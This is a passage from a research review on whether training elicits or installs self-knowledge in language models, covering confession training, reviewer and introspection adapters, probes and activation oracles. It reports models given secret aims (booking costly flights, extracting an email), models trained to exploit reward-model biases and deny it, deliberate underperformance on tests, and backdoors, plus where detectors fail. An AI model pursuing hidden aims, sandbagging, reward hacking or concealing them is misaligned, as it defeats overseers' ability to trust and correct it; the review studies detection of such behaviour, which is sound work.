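Chat training also seems to hide part of a model's ability to detect injected states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a constant vector to improve the reports and added it to the output of a single layer. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms.

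The constant vector is better evidence of an existing ability than an equally accurate LoRA adapter because, like the steering vector that Park and colleagues trained, it is the same in every case. The model must therefore use its existing computation to tell the cases apart, which it need not do with an adapter. However, the constant vector did more than amplify the existing mechanism, since it made the most important of the "No" features matter less and features in later layers matter more.

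These results make it harder to interpret the rise from 7.9% to 95.5% in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's best model. The low starting point may partly reflect a learned habit of denying injected thoughts, in which case the rise overstates what the adapter taught the model. The size of this effect is unknown because the two teams studied different models. Training both a constant vector and a LoRA adapter on the same model and concepts would give a rough estimate. The constant vector's score would indicate how much the chat model could already do, and only the adapter's gain beyond that score would need new computation to explain it.

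## Models trained to admit errors and hidden aims

Someone who trains a model to admit mistakes or hidden aims can't be sure which state the model should report, whereas an experimenter who injects a vector can. The trainer can often find out whether a statement is true, but seldom whether the model believed it. If she trains on labels for truth, the model may learn to judge what is true instead of reporting what it believes.

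### Truth labels and belief labels

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method whose feedback depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports, so they can check its answers about rain, but nobody recorded whether the sun was shining. A direct translator, which reports its own best estimate, could therefore receive the same reward in training as a human simulator, which predicts what the developers would say.

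The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a dishonest system is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internals. A detection head reads activations, but its training loss usually depends only on the head's score, the label and the model's outputs, so the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

One remedy is to establish what the model believes before training or testing a detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no reason to lie, and checks this with five sampled answers per question. The study discards every question on which that answer is false, to test whether detectors can recover knowledge the model clearly has. This is sensible for testing lie detectors, but it leaves only questions on which the model's belief is true, so a detector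 that tracked facts would do as well as one that tracked the model's beliefs.

Models trained to lie pose a different problem, because their false statements may not be lies. Cooney points out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. In seven families of such models, the study found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. The study's own models give better evidence. One treats the user as a woman but hides this. It used the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but said it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender. The belief affected an unrelated task, which comes close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. But showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie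 detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method already catches.

### Training on 770 examples

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and then tested whether it would also admit to hidden aims. They wrote 385 high-school questions and used each in two examples, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model answers honestly. Training covered both of the model's turns, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, the trained model gave a false answer 39% of the time and described its answers correctly 96% of the time.

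The test tasks were very different. The researchers used the system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions to the model, to give it an aim and tell it to keep that aim secret. For example, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive, or get a user to reveal an email address. After up to 150 turns, the researchers asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective. The F1 score for detecting secret aims rose from 0 to 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

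The secret aim that GPT-4.1 confessed to was in its prompt from the start, and the model achieved it in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Training therefore didn't have to teach the model its aim or give it access to a private state, since anyone else with the prompt could also have named the aim. Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, and F1 fell only to 0.90. Training mainly made the model more likely to disclose the aim. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed every detail without such training when the researchers began its answer with "My secret objective is", although this worked much less well when the prompt also supplied a false aim to confess to.

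Aims that a model acquires in training are a harder case, because no text states them. A model might pursue such an aim without being able to describe it, and these experiments don't show whether the same training would help.

### When the model believes the wrong answer

High-school questions can't show whether the training relies on truth or on belief, because GPT-4.1 knows most of the answers. So Li and colleagues built another dataset from the expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, keeping those that GPT-4.1 answered incorrectly in all ten attempts, with the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They took this consistency as evidence that the model believed that answer. They then trained one model to make admissions that matched the truth and another to make admissions that matched the presumed belief.

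| Answer in the first turn | Admission that matches the truth | Admission that matches the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |
| The model's usual wrong answer | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |

The model mostly stopped confessing to hidden aims when the labels matched the truth. It confessed much more when they matched the belief, though still less than after the original training.

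This is some of the best evidence that the effect of training on self-reports can depend on what a model already holds. The belief labels are factually false, so the model couldn't have benefited from them by learning to judge facts better. If factual accuracy explained the benefit, the truth labels should have worked at least as well. The two datasets seem to contain the same questions and first answers, so the difference has to come from how the admissions relate to something in GPT-4.1 before training.

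It is less clear that this something is a belief. The researchers identified it by the model's usual answer, and a model could match the belief labels by checking how probable it finds the earlier answer. That check requires neither coherence between related claims nor consistency across subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask for both. In addition, the outcome measured was whether the model confessed to an instruction in the prompt. The results therefore suggest that belief labels make a model more candid, but not that its later reports about facts accurately describe its beliefs.

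The truth labels may also have done harm. They contradict the model's own judgment in every example, so they could teach it to do the same. In the original dataset, randomly reversing just 10% of the admissions weakened the effect on hidden aims. Testing truth labels on questions where the model has no settled answer would help identify the cause. If the labels were harmless there, the damage would come from contradicting the model. If they also failed there, it might come from any label the model can't predict.

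When a model confidently recalls a false date, hallucination labels based on web searches contradict the model in the same way. Nobody has tested whether the result carries over to detection heads, but if it does, the labels on such dates may harm a detector more than random labelling mistakes do.

### Errors of the model's own making

The effect also depended on whether the model made the errors itself. Li and colleagues trained a version only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation. Its detection of hidden aims fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and it revealed no details on any of the four. The effect partly returned when a system prompt told the model to give false answers, which made the errors more like ones it would produce itself.

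They suggest that the result depends on how much the model had to learn. It could already judge with 99% accuracy whether an earlier answer was right, so training it on admissions alone changed little. Training it only to give false answers lowered that accuracy to 72%. The full method combines the two, making the model less honest while correcting for this, and the larger correction may be what generalizes. If so, the training mostly changes a broad tendency to be honest and does little to improve the model's ability to find its errors.

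Experiments with the system prompt used in training support the same conclusion. When the prompt told the model to admit factual mistakes, the trained model revealed nothing about its aims on two of the four tasks. When the prompt described an assistant that valued honesty above all else, disclosure increased on two tasks. The narrower instruction may have given the model a reason to admit errors but not to disclose its aims.

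The model may instead confess more because the training made it less obedient. Its system prompt told it to keep its aims secret, so ignoring the prompt would lead to more confessions. The researchers tested obedience on 247 conflicts between a system prompt and a user that didn't involve lying, such as a user asking for an opinion that the system prompt forbids. The model followed the system prompt in 72% of cases before training and 61% afterwards. The drop came from the model learning to give false answers.

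Weaker obedience probably explains some of the confessions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It would explain most of them only if the model had largely stopped obeying instructions to keep secrets while its general obedience fell by 11 points. It also does not explain the contrast between truth labels and belief labels well, because both versions apparently trained the model on the same false answers. However, nobody measured obedience in those two versions.

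OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method, which trains a model to admit to undesirable behavior in an output separate from its main answer. According to Dietz and colleagues, the reward for honesty doesn't depend on how well the model did the main task. Whoever gives that reward must still judge whether the confession is true, so the labelling problem remains.

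### A reviewer that joins after the answer

Self-report fine-tuning and confessions both change the weights that produce the answer, whereas the review adapter in Split Personality Training is off until the answer is finished. Dietz and colleagues also try to prevent the reviewer from just predicting what an outside reader would say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes each training task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that invites misbehavior, for example by telling the model to be kind when a user asks for criticism of an essay. Claude sees the model's answers under both prompts, then writes a first-person review that ends in PASS or FAIL. Its labels therefore use information that someone reading only the answer wouldn't have, although Claude still has to infer the model's reasons from its behavior.

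The main test used a copy of Llama-3.3-70B from an auditing game that Anthropic designed. This copy was trained to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. For instance, it unnecessarily adds a country's population in parentheses. It was then trained to deny exploiting these biases. The biases are fictional, so ordinary Llama has no information about them.

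Dietz and colleagues compared two ways of attaching the reviewer. In the masked version, the adapter acts only on tokens after the answer, so the reviewer reads the activations that produced the answer. In the unmasked version, the whole conversation passes through the model again with the adapter on, which changes those activations. They trained each version once on answers by ordinary Llama and once on answers by the copy under audit. The second set of answers left out topics related to reward hacking. The table shows percentages, and its last column is a rough estimate explained below.

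| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy | Estimate at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, no adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | – |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 | 84 |
| Masked, trained on Llama's answers | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 | 86 |
| Masked, trained on audited model's answers | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 90 |
| Unmasked, trained on Llama's answers | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 96 |
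| Unmasked, trained on audited model's answers | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 96 |

At first sight, access to the original activations is worth 13 to 15 points over ordinary Llama, and changing the activations is worth another 9 to 11. But overall accuracy also depends on how readily a reviewer raises an alarm, and ordinary Llama is very reluctant. To separate the two, suppose that each verdict comes from an underlying suspicion score, and that the scores for biased and clean answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

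$$d = z(\text{share flagged}) + z(\text{share passed})$$

where *z*(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. For ordinary Llama this gives −0.10 + 2.12 = 2.02. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, its accuracy would be Φ(2.02/2), or about 84%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

By this estimate, the masked reviewer trained on Llama's answers separates biased from clean answers barely better than ordinary Llama does from the text alone. Most of its apparent advantage comes from flagging more answers as biased. The other masked reviewer does somewhat better, and the unmasked ones do much better. The estimate rests on an unchecked assumption about the scores, but it suggests that most of the improvement appears only when the adapter can change the activations.

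### What the changed activations add

Dietz and colleagues suggest that the adapter could learn to amplify traces of the misbehavior by strengthening directions associated with misalignment at the answer's tokens, so that the reviewer can detect them later. The adapter may also evaluate each sentence of the conversation afresh as it processes the text. The masked reviewer must rely on the activations used to write the answer, whereas the unmasked one can build up its evaluation over the entire text. If the adapter does this, much of the gain would come from evaluating the text better rather than from better access to the internal state that produced the answer.

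Some of what the reviewers report can't have come from their training labels, because none of the adapter's training examples contained the biases. For example, they explained that the model mentioned populations because its reward model favored this, and they named a fictional Oxford study. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the reviewers have access to genuine latent knowledge, which seems right for knowledge stored in the weights.

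Information about biases stored in a model's weights is different from information about what happened during one answer. Given an empty conversation, the reviewer listed habits such as asking for tips in German and adding color words in Spanish. There was no earlier answer whose activations it could have read, so it must have used information in its weights. The same information would let it spot a needless population figure in any text, whoever wrote it. A researcher could test this by having another model add such figures and checking whether the reviewer flags them as often.

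Ordinary Llama lacked both the knowledge of the biases and the training as a reviewer, so the comparison with it can't show how much each one contributed. Adding a review adapter to ordinary Llama and giving it the same text would separate the two effects.

Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate the role of the model's own reasoning in a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. They swapped the system prompts of test conversations, so that answers written under a neutral prompt appeared under a biased one and vice versa. Swapping lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's. Gemma never had Qwen's intentions, so they attribute 4.5 of the 9.2 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's own reasoning. This assumes the cues were equally strong in both sets of answers. If Gemma's answers depended more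 visibly on the prompt, surface cues could explain more than 4.5 points of the drop.

The size of the masking effect is uncertain for two further reasons. The team trained each version only once, so another random seed might have given a different gap. They also tried two to four wordings of the request for a review and reported the best. For reviewers trained on the audited model's answers, wording changed accuracy by up to 9 points, about the same as the gap between 87.3% and 96.0%. The unmasked version was more accurate with both kinds of training data, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance.

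The adapter outperformed linear probes on Qwen3-14B, by 93.9% to 88.2% on familiar topics and by 90.6% to 81.0% on new ones. Its lead was larger on new topics, whereas a reviewer that had only learned what each type of misbehavior looks like should have had a smaller lead there. However, reviewers were very bad at noticing fabricated statistics unless their training included them. Dietz and colleagues think a model may represent that it is flattering a user but not that it has fabricated a number. If they are right, a reviewer that learns to catch fabricated statistics may have learned this largely from the labels.

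### Asking a model what its training changed

Other researchers train adapters to report what fine-tuning has done to a model. The labels are again reliable because the researchers choose each change themselves. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message contained a secret code. They trained one adapter across 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

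For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. Every copy was asked the same question, so the question couldn't reveal the topic, and the adapter had not been trained on the test topics. The information about the topic must therefore have come from each copy's weights.

However, the skill did not carry over to other kinds of fine-tuning. When the team applied the adapter to copies fine-tuned on news stories, its answers scored 1.25 for similarity to the headline, where the lowest possible score is 1. An adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22 on these copies and 1.22 on hidden topics. Adapters trained to name the secret codes failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model only has to activate a version of the hidden behavior to name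 its topic, but must work backwards through whatever detects the code to name the code. If so, the answer only looks like a self-description, because the adapter is making the model bring up basketball without the code, much as an injected vector makes a model talk about bread.

Shenoy and colleagues used more varied training for their introspection adapters. They implanted behaviors from eight categories in 682 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, including odd habits, harmful role-play, backdoors and deliberate failure on tests. They trained the adapter used in most of their tests on six of these categories. They then applied it to AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalties, and have learned to deny them. An AI investigator with the adapter and ten guesses per model identified 59% of the behaviors, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.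 The adapter described the behavior correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

### Reading or recognition

An adapter could detect a behavior in a particular model, or it could match the model to a familiar type and report a behavior typical of that type. Either method would produce correct reports on models that resemble the training copies.

The small size of some successful adapters suggests that they help a model read a signal it already contains. On Qwen3-14B, adding a constant vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.4 times the rate without an adapter, even though the vector can't itself distinguish the models. Shenoy and colleagues also studied a model that habitually added safety warnings to every sentence, converting its middle-layer activations into word probabilities as if those layers were the last. Without an adapter, words related to the habit appeared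 in the middle layers but faded before the final layer. With an adapter, they persisted to the final layer. This is the expected result if the adapter sharpens an existing signal, but it comes from only one behavior.

A further experiment started from a model that already had a hidden behavior, so every training copy shared it, and no label mentioned it. If anything, the training taught the adapter to leave it out. The adapter still reported the behavior in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 0% without it. The rate was 22% to 26% when the same behaviors were added to a model only after the adapter's training.

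The adapter's mistakes look more like recognition, because it tends to report behaviors from its training set even on models that lack them. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had helped build to deliberately underperform on tests. It typically claimed that the model would get questions on some subject wrong unless the user supplied a password, a feature of the training copies that these two models didn't have. The adapter claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but also in 15.8% of answers on misaligned models that don't underperform. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately, a single such claim would raise the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%.

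Training on more categories of copies helps, up to a point. With one category, an adapter on Qwen3-14B correctly described 20.5% of new behaviors of the kinds used in training, and with seven it described 64.4%. But a broader training set also makes more of the test behaviors familiar, so an adapter that only recognized familiar behaviors could improve in the same way. On AuditBench, which is a better test, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped rising. The choice of categories also affected the answers. Adding copies with harmless personas to a Llama adapter's training lowered its success rate on misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. An adapter that only read the model being tested shouldn't depend so much on which behaviors were common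 in training.

The best explanation may be that the model supplies a partial signal and the adapter fills in the rest from patterns it learned in training. Shenoy and colleagues describe the result as faithful introspection in their conference abstract. In their full paper, they argue more cautiously that the adapters elicit a latent ability, but don't claim introspection in the strict sense of access to facts about oneself that the training data couldn't supply.

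Implanted behaviors may be unusually easy to detect, because the implanting itself leaves traces. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, avoided implanted behaviors by downloading 213 fine-tuned adapters that other people had made for ordinary purposes. They measured whether each adapter had made its base model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, then trained introspection adapters to report the change. The table shows accuracy and F1 scores in percent, averaged over two base models.

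| Test | Most common answer | Probe | Standard introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar kinds of harm | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| Familiar models, new kinds of harm | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| New models, new kinds of harm | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 |

When both the models and the kinds of harm were new, the standard adapter was barely better than always giving the most common answer from training, and a probe on the same activations did slightly better than the adapter. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write descriptions, and these were far better than the ones the fine-tuned models wrote without an adapter.

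Yoshida and colleagues also examined how the adapter reaches its verdict. They gave the same question to pairs of models, one safer and one riskier than its base model. Just before the model said "safer" or "riskier", they replaced the contribution of one model's fine-tuning with that of the other. If the adapter read the effect of fine-tuning at that point, its verdict should have changed. The standard adapter's verdict moved only slightly, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The verdict moved more reliably in a redesigned adapter that receives the fine-tuning's contribution as a separate input. This adapter averaged 41.3 on new models and new kinds of harm. The standard adapter may still use the fine-tuning indirectly. In both designs, the verdict depended most on what the original weights computed in the late layers, from activations that the fine-tuning had already altered.

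## Tests that separate knowledge already present from knowledge added by training

Two detectors with the same AUC can differ in how many labels they needed, how well they work with the adapter off, and how they respond when someone alters a feature of the base model. Researchers can use these differences to test whether training elicited an existing signal, sharpened it or installed a new one. If an adapter achieves a higher AUC than a frozen probe, either the probe was poor or training changed the signal.

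### How many labels the detector needs

A detector that only has to find a signal should need fewer labels than one that has to build it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* expresses this as a number of bits. Like the message length of Voita and Titov, the measure adds up the cost of each label for the detector as it stood just before it trained on that label. It then subtracts what the same number of new labels would cost the finished detector:

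$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the detector after *i* − 1 examples, and *L*_test is the finished detector's average loss per label on new examples. The difference estimates how much information the detector learned from the labels and can use on new examples.

Suppose two detectors each train on 1,000 birth years. Both need 1 bit to encode a label at the start of training and 0.4 bits at the end. For the first detector, the number of bits per label falls steadily over the first 50 labels and then stays at 0.4. It averages 0.3 bits above that final level over those 50 labels, so the excess description length is 15 bits. For the second, it falls steadily over all 1,000 labels, so the excess description length is 300 bits. The detectors end up equally good, but the second needed twenty times as much information from the labels.

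The measure is about zero for coin-flip labels. A thousand of them take about 1,000 bits to encode, and a thousand new ones take just as many after training, even if the detector has memorized the old ones. The measure is therefore unaffected by the memorization that makes accuracy on control tasks hard to interpret.

The paper predicts that, as the training set grows, the excess per example falls from the start if training elicits an existing ability, but rises at first if training teaches a new one. The rise occurs when a task has many separate parts. In the earlier example of the reference book that is wrong about forty families, a label for one family gives no information about the others. If each training example came from one of these families, chosen at random, it would take about 171 examples on average to cover all forty. The paper also reports that first teaching a model a related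 skill cut the information a task required by a factor of 10 to 100.

Another proposed test measures the number of bits of training information per trainable parameter at which small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning. This threshold is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and above 1 for teaching. The test is of little use for detectors, because yes-or-no labels carry so little information. Park and colleagues' 132 labels come to about 0.03 bits per parameter of their vector, whether the vector elicits existing knowledge or adds new knowledge.

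*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* supports the idea that a model learns facts faster when it already has some knowledge of them. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the codes for 800 medical terms (the code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). The model counted as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 sampled answers was correct before training. It learned those codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. The paper's discussion gives these figures as 100% and 60%, but only 98.4% and 69.7% fit its overall rate of 71.9%.

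Latent codes may be more common in medical writing, but latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the study adjusted for several measures of how common they were. The study also trained the model on 400 gene-related terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. The model then got only 22 of these right, mostly among the 40 or so with latent traces. No training label contained the codes for those terms, so the model must have had some information about them beforehand.

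A detector that learns from few labels is less likely to have memorized a list of names. But the number of labels doesn't show whether training used a clear signal that was already present or strengthened a faint one, because either may take few labels. It also doesn't show what the signal represents, and it depends on the learning rate and other training settings. A researcher should therefore compare the detector with reference tasks trained in the same way, such as detecting a property that the base model clearly represents and recognizing an arbitrary list of people.

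### Taking the head back to the base model

The simplest test is to switch off the adapter and run the trained head on the base model's activations. AUC should barely change if the signal was elicited and should fall to chance if it was installed. It may also fall to chance if the signal was sharpened, because the adapter may have moved the signal to a direction that did not encode it in the base model. To distinguish a sharpened signal from an installed one, the researcher also needs to fit new probes to the base model at several layers, including at least one small nonlinear probe. These probes should detect a sharpened signal but not an installed one.

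A probe can remain useful even after further training substantially rotates directions in a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, using contrasting prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

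To compare the rotation with the loss, Tsatsos converted AUC into the distance between the two classes in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If rotation were the only problem and the classes were round clouds, a turn of 30° would leave a probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation available in the new model. For the reasoning models, the angles predicted 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation probably lay in directions that the probes ignore. In the reasoning models, directions that had nothing to do with harm, such as whether a prompt began with "How", had turned by similar amounts.

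A large angle between a trained head and a base probe is weak evidence that training added the feature, partly because the angle depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations because a few very large coordinates made the raw cosines vary between 0.63 and 0.99 in one model family.

The developers of these models weren't training them to make his probes work better, whereas detector training pushes activations along the head's own direction. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in the training itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to write fewer toxic replies, then tested three sets of probes on it: those used in training, others fitted before training but held out of it, and new ones fitted afterwards. In the DPO runs, they used either a text classifier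 or the probes to pick the better reply in each pair. In the other runs, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments but penalized activations that the probes scored as toxic. The table shows the AUCs.

| Training | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
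| Imitation with probe penalty | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

In the imitation runs, the model's representations seem to have shifted slightly away from the probes it was trained against, but newly trained probes could still detect toxicity well. A head can therefore stop working while the information is still in the model.

The fresh probes' score of 0.770 in the first row understates the information that was available. A held-out linear probe reached 0.866, and a fresh one could have chosen the same direction, so the fitting must have missed that direction. The cause may have been too few toxic examples. Training had reduced toxic replies to 11%, so if the fresh probes used 500 examples, as the original ones did, only about 55 were toxic. A researcher who finds no signal in a base model should first check that the probe had enough examples of both classes. Wehner and Fritz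 ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

Held-out probes can also help test for sharpening. A researcher can fit them to the base model before detector training begins, using labels from another source. If the adapter amplifies the signal these probes read, their AUC should rise when the adapter is switched on. The AUC should not rise if the adapter adds an unrelated direction, but it may also fail to rise if the adapter moves the old signal elsewhere, so only a rise is informative.

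### The size and direction of the weight change

If the base model already has most of what a task requires, an adapter should have little to change. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, built a test on this idea to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer. They train a small adapter towards some content and compare its update Δ*W* with the frozen weights *W*:

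$$E = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W\rangle}{\lVert W \rVert\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert}$$

*E* is the relative size of the update and *C* is its cosine similarity with the existing weights. Familiar content should give a small *E* and a large *C*. To judge what counts as small, they train another adapter on shuffled labels and compute

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{shuffled}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{shuffled}} \rVert + \lVert \Delta W_{\text{real}} \rVert}$$

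If the real labels are no easier to fit than shuffled ones, ρ is 0.5. If the shuffled labels need an update of size 6 and the real ones an update of size 2, ρ is 0.75.

On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, the method distinguished images the classifier had trained on from other images with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.98. The AUCs were lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories (0.57 to 0.84), and on handwritten digits (0.69). In another test, training images and new images of the same category needed updates of about the same size, while images of unfamiliar things needed larger ones. Arazzi and Nocera conclude that the method measures familiarity with a kind of content, not memory of particular images, but this is hard to reconcile with the high scores for identifying training images.

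The paper also tests the method on untrained networks to check that it doesn't just measure how hard the content is to fit. In trained networks, update size separated familiar from unfamiliar content with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.99. In untrained networks, the AUCs were 0.21 to 0.25, below the 0.5 expected by chance, although the paper reports that the differences were within measurement noise.

Training a hallucination detector should take a smaller update than training on shuffled labels if it elicits or sharpens an existing signal, and about as large an update if it installs an arbitrary list. Update size would be supporting evidence at most. A language model already represents obscurity, so a detector of obscurity would also need only a small update. Carrying a memory signal through forty layers might take a larger change than marking a few names at one layer, so a sharpened signal could look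 more like an installed one. Arazzi and Nocera tested only image classifiers, so nobody knows how well *E* and *C* work for adapters in language models.

### Planted facts

In the tests so far, researchers have to infer what the base model knew. They can instead control what it knows by fine-tuning it on invented facts before attaching the detector. If the detector responds to the model's knowledge, its scores on those facts should change once the model has learned them. If detector training only taught it a rule about the text, its scores should stay the same.

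This fine-tuning changes more than the model's knowledge of the facts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to do something narrow, such as believe false facts about baking or give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

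A detector could therefore respond to a general trace such as "this is about baking" rather than to whether the model knows a particular fact. Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because all the training texts share a topic. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, but it also made one small Llama model less likely to learn the false facts. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

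A better design makes the people in both classes equally familiar to the model. Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 people and fine-tunes the base model on the same number of texts about each, but includes birth years for only 500 of them. The model can recall those 500 years but has to guess the rest. She then attaches a detector trained earlier on real people and asks the model for all 1,000 birth years. A detector that reads the memory signal, whether training elicited that signal or sharpened it, should score the guessed years higher than the recalled ones, while a detector that learned to flag obscure people should score both groups about the same.

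A detector could fail this test and still detect guessing in ordinary use, because a model may recall a fact learned from a few hundred similar texts differently from one learned in pretraining. A pass is easier to interpret, but the researcher should confirm that the model recalls the taught years when the question is reworded.

### Readers that see only the text

If a reader without access to the activations does as well as the detector, the detector's accuracy is no evidence that it uses a private state. Tsatsos compared his probes with a classifier that counted short strings of characters in the prompt. On prompts with alarming words in both classes, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and the text classifier had 0.728. On an independent set, the probes had 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier had 0.640, so the apparent advantage of reading activations depended heavily on the test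 set.

The text-only reader for a hallucination detector should be a different language model trained on the same labels, because a copy of the base model would recompute the same activations from the text and so have access to the same memory signal. The other model may do worse only because it is a weaker reader, and even if it does equally well, the detector may still use a private signal that happens to give the same answers. The most informative examples are those where only one of the models has the relevant knowledge, as in the comparison by Ashuach and colleagues.

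An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which researchers insert into the oracle's computation. Training the oracle doesn't change the model under study, so it can't add knowledge to that model. But the oracle may draw on its own knowledge instead of the activations, which makes it hard to tell where an answer comes from.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested decoders of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained decoder given the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 64% of the time on average, as was the same Llama model when given only the text.

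They then fine-tuned a target model on biographies of imaginary people with made-up foods, sports and countries. A decoder that had never seen these biographies answered no questions correctly. After the decoder was also trained on such biographies, it was right 24% of the time, averaged over six kinds of question. When they gave this trained decoder activations from a target that had never seen the biographies, it was right 27% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of both figures. But the decoder did no better when the target knew the facts, so there is little sign that it read them from the target's activations.

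A decoder can also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from only the first part, and asked it about the second. A language model wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to infer from the first part's text. Training on these questions made the oracles' answers more specific. But oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, so an oracle's failure to answer a question isn't evidence that the activations lack the answer.

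The choice of metric can also hide a signal. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right 50% of the time because it usually answered "No", but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. The logic model that always answered "YES" had the same problem.

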